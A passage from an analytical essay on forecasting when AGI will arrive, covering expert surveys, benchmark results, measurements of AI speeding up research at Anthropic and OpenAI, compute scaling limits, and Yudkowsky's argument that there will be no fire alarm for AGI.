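| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

People with early dates forecast higher benchmark scores. Epoch AI shows this in a chart for FrontierMath but gives no correlation coefficient. It also compares the accuracy of people with early and late dates on the five benchmarks. Respondents with dates up to 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those with later dates had a mean of +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. After a year of results, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), even though the groups had made different predictions.

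Respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI forecast the benchmarks as well as those who gave earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the median benchmark forecasts were about right, which "would naively indicate" that AI was on track to reach human level in 2030, the respondents' median date. The same reasoning supports the later dates too. Later dates can also rest on doubts about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

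The survey also included few people with very long timelines. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the later group expected it by 2040. A comparison with people who expect it around 2060 might have given a different result.

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported a score of about 25%. The survey put the score at 24% after allowing for cost, which was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement had a much higher median forecast, which turned out to be too high. The overall median was close to the result because it combined both sets of forecasts. Response dates could therefore distort a comparison between people with short and long timelines if one group tended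 to answer earlier.

Revenue reached $30.4 billion, which surprised nearly everyone. Respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 58% of these ranges did. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error. According to Epoch AI, the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

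Some results also depended on judgment. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as high. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected this question to have no clear answer, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Epoch AI counted it as a "yes" in its final table.

The 2026 survey closed on 25 January of that year and covered subjects including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. AI Digest does not seem to have published the forecasts broken down by respondents' AGI timelines, and the final scores cannot be known before the year ends.

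### LiveCodeBench Pro and the case for underestimation

The expert panel's clearest early miss came from its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, when it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast. Because the forecasts are for the highest score, the final result cannot be lower than 33%.

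The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes mainly from this result that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" AI progress. The post also cites the low benchmark forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

A reader commented on the post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. If a model had a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time. At least one of five such models would do so about 22% of the time. Luck may therefore have contributed, although anyone forecasting the highest score should have allowed for some luck.

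As with the 2023 project's questions, early results favor forecasters who expected higher scores, because a record score can only rise. AI Digest's benchmark questions avoid this problem because they all resolved at the end of 2025. The median forecast was clearly too low on two of these benchmarks, too high on one and close on two.

The panel's error on LiveCodeBench Pro would be evidence against late AGI dates if the panelists who expected late AGI had made the lowest forecasts, but the published figures do not show whether they did. Some panelists expected much more progress than the median expert did, including the top quarter of superforecasters, who forecast at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out what the forecasters who are most accurate on such questions believe about other topics.

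### The disputed scenario question

The panel's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any software engineer. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The experts' average forecasts were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which Murphy and colleagues initially reported as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

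One critic objected that the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panelists who expected less had no slower option to choose. A report co-author replied that these panelists could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some panelists thought it had already come true. The co-author agreed that wording can affect answers and that the results should include the "best match" condition.

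The critic also objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Three panelists could each give an expected share of 23% for the rapid scenario and still disagree about the chance that a majority chooses it. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid, and so sees no chance of a majority. Another expects the whole panel to agree and gives a 23% chance that everyone chooses rapid, so the chance of a majority is also 23%. The third gives almost a 46% chance that just over half the panel chooses rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it, so the chance of a majority is almost 46%.

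The author at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that letting a panel judge the outcome is an established way to reward good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later changed the wording to say the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A comment below the institute's launch post says the post was corrected too and credits titotal. This pseudonymous writer discussed the error with the institute and published a full account of it.

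The correction matters for AGI timelines because the rapid scenario is close to what many people mean by AGI. If the 23% by 2030 were a probability, it would be higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the experts' medians in spring 2026. The two surveys used different definitions, and views may have changed in between, so the figures need not match. But anyone who relied on the original wording would have thought the panel expected AGI much sooner than its AGI forecasts indicate. The AGI question in the spring survey avoided this ambiguity because experts gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists.

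## Automation of AI research: an early measure on which the forecasts differ

Most near-term questions in these surveys and tournaments are about what AI will be able to do. A question about how fast AI research is moving could separate short from long timelines sooner, because many short timelines depend on AI speeding up its own development, as in *AI 2027*, while many long ones assume that this won't happen soon or won't last. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing measurements from inside their own research. METR's November report on Anthropic is the strongest counterexample so far to the claim that near-term results are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, although few people had forecast the quantity it measured.

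### When the feedback loop sustains itself

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power, and a more capable model can help researchers find the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

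Suppose a company's algorithms have an efficiency score of 100 and researchers add 10 points a year, which is growth of 10%. Once the score reaches 200, they must add 20 points a year to keep growth at 10%. If better AI lets them add 30, growth rises to 15% and the acceleration sustains itself. If they add only 15, growth falls to 7.5%, even though AI is helping and the yearly gain is larger than before. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each 1% improvement in the algorithms must therefore raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%. In older industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, the corresponding increase has been well below 1%, because new ideas get harder to find.

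For AI, Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × research gain from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index gains when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The second term must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. This is because tripling efficiency adds about seven points, and seven successive 15% gains nearly triple research effort, as the next tripling of efficiency requires.

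The real gain per point seems to be smaller than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, while 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

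That conclusion could easily change with the inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and Anthropic would be above it based on the same staff survey. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because companies are using far more computing power to run AI agents. If so, each unit of effort yields less progress and the threshold is higher.

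Even a loop that meets the condition may soon stall. For example, if training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations "growth spurts". They also think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow tasks whose results a program can check, so AI might get much better at improving algorithms while remaining far from AGI.

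### Doing more of the work

The most quoted measurements are of how much of the research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index for rating its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" work at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, but none was at AL5.

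Such a share is hard to convert into a research speedup. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the same work would take 74% of the time, so research would go about 35% faster. The speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. But if the work Claude leads is largely extra work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, the effect on progress could be close to zero.

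OpenAI's measurements raise the same difficulty. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People had also intervened in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

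More output doesn't guarantee faster progress either. Anthropic engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if coding and other research work are needed in fixed proportions, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. A reader calculated that for a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, code output would at most double. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers now write much more code for each result, perhaps because code is now easy enough to produce that they can waste it. Another reader said AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

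Human work that AI doesn't speed up can also limit progress. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agent use. For reasons like these, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate metrics for how much of AI research is automated and how that affects progress.

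### A test outside the companies

METR tested what AI agents could achieve alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR used interviews with two of them and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on improving a record from March 2026. At that rate, people would have achieved a gain of about 4% for $10,000, but The Decoder reports that the AI models made only small contributions.

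METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The test was also hard, because people had already found the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit in an apple harvest. Such a robot is very useful in a new orchard but much less useful in one that people have already picked. If AI agents work like this, they could speed up research temporarily, which a person with a long timeline could accept.

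### How fast Anthropic is progressing

A change in the speed of progress affects a forecast AGI date most directly. Someone in 2026 might expect AGI in 2050 because it seems 24 years away at the old pace. If the whole field permanently moved twice as fast, they would have to bring that date forward to 2038. If they learned only that AI leads a quarter of the work, they would not know how far to move it.

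METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure the speed of AI progress there. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was a speedup of about twofold, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

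METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, the rest of Anthropic's progress must have more than doubled in speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would then account for about 58% of the earlier progress and algorithms for 42%. To double the total without any change in the growth of compute, algorithms would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast as before, because

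0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 3.4 ≈ 2

These figures are industry-wide, so the result is only a rough guide to Anthropic. It does show that different numbers in METR's report apply to forecasts of overall progress and forecasts of algorithmic progress.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi, and 1.7 times in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, in which case average growth would rise only temporarily. But the unreleased models continued the faster trend after Mythos, which makes this explanation less likely.

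However, METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of METR's team disagreed with one another about parts of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

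Staff polls suggest a far larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, the doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the new model scored no more than five points higher on the index. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making each employee faster does not speed up the company by the same amount.

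### What the two camps had predicted

The table sets out what each camp could have been expected to predict, and whether anyone did so in advance.

| Indicator | Short-timeline view | Long-timeline view | Written down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | A rapid rise | A rapid rise is possible if AI takes the easier work | No; the index was new |
| OpenAI's automated research intern by September 2026 | Likely | Possible, since the tasks are well defined | By OpenAI, in October 2025 |
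| Eight times as much code at Anthropic | Likely | Possible, if people remain the bottleneck | No known forecast |
| Anthropic progresses about twice as fast | Eventually, but few expected it in 2026 | Unlikely soon, or temporary | Mostly by people who took such acceleration seriously |

The first three readings have likelihood ratios fairly close to 1, because a person with a long timeline could accept all of them. The last is different, but it surprised even people who had thought a lot about acceleration, including the AI Futures Project. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

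Comparable forecasts from the long-timeline camp are scarce. In November 2025, both sides of the *AI 2027* debate agreed that partial automation would speed up AI research only moderately, but they gave no number, and a twofold speed-up might or might not count as moderate. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by Cunningham and colleagues that METR published in August 2025, offers the nearest numerical comparison. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would accelerate threefold by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. Such an acceleration would shift the odds toward the experts' forecast by a factor of 2.5, whereas its absence would shift them toward the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.15.

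Anthropic may already be well on the way to that threefold figure. Index scores have risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so when scores rise twice as fast, the growth rate of effective compute has also doubled. The top of METR's range would reach the threshold, though one company's result may not hold for the whole field.

Readers with different timelines draw opposite conclusions from these data. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. Naam points to the slow growth in the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI. Both could be right about the facts, because researchers can save a lot of time by delegating many short tasks even if AI is not taking on longer ones. They disagree about whether the savings will keep growing. Naam's evidence suggests that people will still have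 to direct the work, in which case their time will limit how much research can speed up.

### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The most useful evidence would come from repeating METR's measurement in late 2027 with the same baseline and with unreleased models included. If, to use invented figures, the short-timelines camp gave a 50% chance that progress would reach three times the old rate by then and the long-timelines camp gave 5%, reaching that rate would favor short timelines by 10 to 1. Falling short would favor long timelines by 1.9 to 1. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, the result would fit neither camp's view well, since it would suggest that the feedback loop from automating AI research was not sustaining itself but would still bring AGI sooner than the old rate would. A return to the old rate would suggest that the speedup was temporary.

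METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the relevant analysis. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

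OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes this as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. Missing the date would count against the fastest forecasts, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the target, and a forecaster with long timelines could accept that it had if the system only carried out other people's ideas. The result would distinguish the forecasts much better if OpenAI said in advance how often the system must complete projects without intervention, whether it must choose its own research questions, and who outside the company will judge the results.

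Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder prediction in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. If this happens, it would favor Clark's view by 12 to 1 over that of a skeptic who gave it a 5% chance. If it doesn't, the result would favor the skeptic by about 2.4 to 1. But waiting for full autonomy could mean missing an earlier signal. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

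Companies could also release the figures that Cunningham and colleagues need for their calculation, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the division of research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. A randomized trial of how much a more capable model helps would be better still. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would show how much a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow automated research. Even so, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

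Deliberate slowdowns will complicate all these readings. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, and that OpenAI's chief scientist also hoped for a slowdown. If companies slow down, weak progress in 2027 will not show that the feedback loop has faded. The effect of a narrower restriction may be harder to see. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power it allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

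## Why the strongest evidence comes late

Measurements inside AI companies might separate short timelines from long ones by 2028, but most other strong evidence will probably take longer. Each year that passes without AGI is only weak evidence against short timelines. While spending on AI grows quickly, people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it much later both expect AI to improve quickly. The wider economy takes time to respond to a new technology, so output and employment figures will probably be among the last to change.

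### How much a year without AGI counts

Imagine two forecasters at the end of 2026 who each think AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it. One has a median of three years, which implies a 20.6% chance each year. The other has a median of 24 years, or 2050, which implies 2.8%. The first gives a probability of 2^(−t/3) that AGI will still not exist after t years, and the second gives 2^(−t/24). The likelihood ratio in favor of the long timeline is therefore

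2^(−t/24) / 2^(−t/3) = 2^(7t/24)

The likelihood ratio favoring the long timeline is 1.2 after one year without AGI, 1.8 after three years and 7.5 after ten. Someone who began at even odds would still give the short timeline a 45% probability at the end of 2027, 35% at the end of 2029 and 12% at the end of 2036. The exact length of the long timeline hardly matters. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work. Using that as the long timeline's median instead of 24 years lowers the ten-year ratio only to 7.1.

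A short timeline that concentrates its probability in a few years loses credibility faster once those years pass without AGI. Suppose a third forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 30% in 2029, 30% in 2030, 15% in 2031 and 5% later. The median is again three years. The table shows how strongly the absence of AGI would favor the 24-year timeline over each short one.

| No AGI by the end of | Against a constant 20.6% a year | Against the concentrated forecast |
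|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2028 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 2031 | 2.7 | 17 |

A first year without AGI is very little evidence against the concentrated forecast, which puts little probability on that year. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, the concentrated forecast has nearly failed, while the constant one is still quite credible.

Some real forecasts will be seriously tested sooner. Lifland and colleagues, for example, gave probabilities of 35 to 65% that an AI would surpass top human experts before 2028. If none does, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, that result would favor a forecaster who gave 3% over their lowest figure by 1.5 to 1 and over their highest by 2.8 to 1.

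AGI's arrival would immediately end the need to estimate its date. If it came in 2027, the forecaster with the constant three-year timeline would have given that year about seven times the probability that the 24-year forecaster did. It would take almost ten years without AGI to shift the odds between them equally far the other way. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a prediction with the same asymmetry. AGI's arrival by that date would refute it, but if the prediction comes true, it will favor the 24-year timeline over either three-year one by only 1.8 to 1.

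Even the arrival of AGI will settle the dispute only if people agree that it has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, might not have a majority who agree until some time after the first system qualifies.

### Why growth in computing power should slow around 2030

Benjamin Todd argues for a turning point in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026). By his figures, more training compute and better algorithms have together raised effective compute about twelvefold a year. People with short timelines and people with long ones can both attribute fast progress to this growth, so fast progress does little to separate the two views while the growth lasts.

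AI scaling could technically continue until about 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, estimated that by then a developer could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Electricity would probably be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips. But the developer would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

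A year later, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that investors would not keep up the pace. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns before they commit to the next expansion, and they have to wait longer each time. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

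Todd argues that chip supply could also slow progress. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Once they use all of it, their supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which depends on machines from a single supplier, ASML. Todd thinks chip production might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if the supply of new researchers also ran short.

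Money could run short first. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Some of the companies had already turned to outside investors, and Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares.

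Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows annual spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly flat until 2030. But these forecasts have a poor record. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

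The leading companies showed little sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Worldwide, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant further slowing.

The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's total AI computing power for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the total in 2025. If their combined use grew threefold to fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% between 2028 and 2033. This estimate is rough because it treats growth in spending as growth in computing power, but it is another reason to expect a slowdown around 2030.

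Growth in training compute could continue if AI earned enough to pay for it. Todd puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year and says it was growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion in less than three years, and he thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to AGI. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without such commercial success, funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

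### What progress after a slowdown would reveal

As long as computing power grows threefold a year, it is hard to tell how much of AI's progress comes from that growth and how much from AI's own contribution to research. If the growth slows but progress continues at the old pace, AI's own contribution becomes a much more likely explanation.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen without that contribution. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. If horizons and computing power have both grown at constant rates, then

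growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore also halves the growth rate of the horizon. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model requires, although they leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

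A forecast based on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections moved the date when AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. The 2033 date now looks too late because the forecast started from the trend of horizons doubling every seven months. At METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days, horizons would pass one month in 2027, before the projected slowdown. The recent acceleration also casts doubt on the assumption that horizons grow at a constant rate.

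The proportional rule still shows how far apart the predictions could be. If growth in computing power fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time for horizons would rise from 131 to 355 days. Over two years, horizons would become about four times as long, compared with 48 times at the old rate. A gap that large should be visible even with METR's wide margins of error, if METR had long enough tasks to measure it. At present, steady and accelerating curves still predict similar horizons a year ahead.

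| | Progress stays fast | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power still grows quickly | Both camps expected this | Favors long timelines |
| Growth in computing power has slowed | Favors short timelines | Favors long timelines if investors lost confidence in AI, but neither camp if governments or companies chose to slow down |

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner than the compute argument alone implies. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, mainly improves abilities with easily checked results, and that letting models think for longer quickly becomes expensive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that each halving of a model's remaining error had taken a million times as much computing power.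 Computing power would take about ten years to grow that much at fourfold growth a year, and 34 years at 1.5-fold growth. If progress slows in 2027 while computing power is still growing quickly, long timelines will gain support earlier than Todd's argument suggests.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would remain fast even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years, which is nearly 60% of the twelvefold pace on a logarithmic scale. But this assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast as before. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would slow as growth in the computing power available for experiments slowed.

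Todd expects the "moment of truth" between 2028 and 2032. If AI cannot contribute much to AI research by then, he thinks the yearly chance of reaching AGI will fall substantially. His rough probabilities imply a smaller fall. He puts a 40% chance on AI having transformative effects within a few years and a 30% chance on this happening later but before 2036. If "within a few years" means through 2029, these figures imply a yearly chance of about 16% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. He warns that his estimates could easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

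### Why economic figures lag behind

Even if AI revenue keeps growing very fast, it will be small compared with the world economy until shortly before 2030. If it tripled every year from $100 billion in 2026, it would reach $900 billion in 2028, less than 1% of world output, and $8.1 trillion in 2030, nearly 8%. Some of that revenue would replace other spending without adding to output. Ordinary economic growth in 2028 is therefore compatible with AGI in 2030.

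New abilities also take time to become products. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that drugs approved by 2030 must already be in development, so AI's contributions to new drugs are unlikely to reach the market by then under current rules. It also forecasts less progress in physical research than in digital work. AI's effects on employment could also lag. According to 80,000 Hours, AI is still unreliable on tasks that take people more than a few hours, while most office jobs involve much longer projects and coordination with other people. Legal requirements and a preference for dealing with people could delay these effects further.

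The lag may be shorter than with earlier technologies. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a recorded discussion, one speaker says that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected obstacles have not appeared so far. *AI in 2040* also includes a forecast that economic growth could reach 10% a year by 2035. One speaker jokes that economists will find this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low. Growth in 2035 should be good evidence of which group was right, but that is nine years away.

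These delays affect what people should bet on. A commenter on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed consequences, such as changes in unemployment, economic growth or energy use. Someone who correctly predicted AGI in 2029 could still lose a bet on unemployment that year. If Yudkowsky is right that output will stay on trend until the world ends, people will never get any warning from growth figures.

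### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people will not agree on a clear sign of AGI even a few years before it arrives. He started from a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

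Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that only a working AGI would create this kind of shared knowledge about AGI.

Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough often looks distant until it is very close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If experts say "fifty years" both when a technology is fifty years away and when it is two years away, their estimate is almost useless as evidence. But Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often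 such surprises happen.

Milestones are also hard to interpret, because an impressive result may mean that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky thought the chess computer Deep Blue's victory in 1997 mostly taught us about chess, but that AlphaGo's success at Go showed more general progress. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which could be an alarm if people widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI reached a gold-medal score in 2025, but there had been no such agreement.

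The argument is mainly about agreement, so it doesn't rule out strong early evidence. An observation can have a large likelihood ratio for someone who has thought about it carefully and still leave most people unconvinced. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic may be an example.

Part of Yudkowsky's prediction has held up poorly. He thought the signs would have to be very obvious before people felt free to say that AGI might be ten years away. Yet 80,000 Hours quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describing it as near, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in June 2026 that it was "only a few years" away. Either the signs are now obvious or Yudkowsky overestimated how reluctant people would be to say so. His prediction that experts would keep disagreeing has held up so far.

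Most of the direct replies came in comments on the essay. A reader with a longer timeline broadly accepted that there would be no alarm, but objected to Yudkowsky's point that someone might already have built AGI in secret, arguing that the absence of any sign of it was still weak evidence that nobody had. Another compared the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Just before the one comes up, a player still correctly expects to need 20 more rolls on average. The forecaster with a constant yearly chance is in the same position, because the median estimate stays at three years away until AGI arrives.

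Another reader suggested that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood, and that they could similarly choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone in advance and train themselves to act on it. Others proposed asking researchers what their "personal fire alarm" is and how much warning it would give. Yudkowsky had tried a similar question on a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and only two eventually answered.

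## Adding up many weak observations

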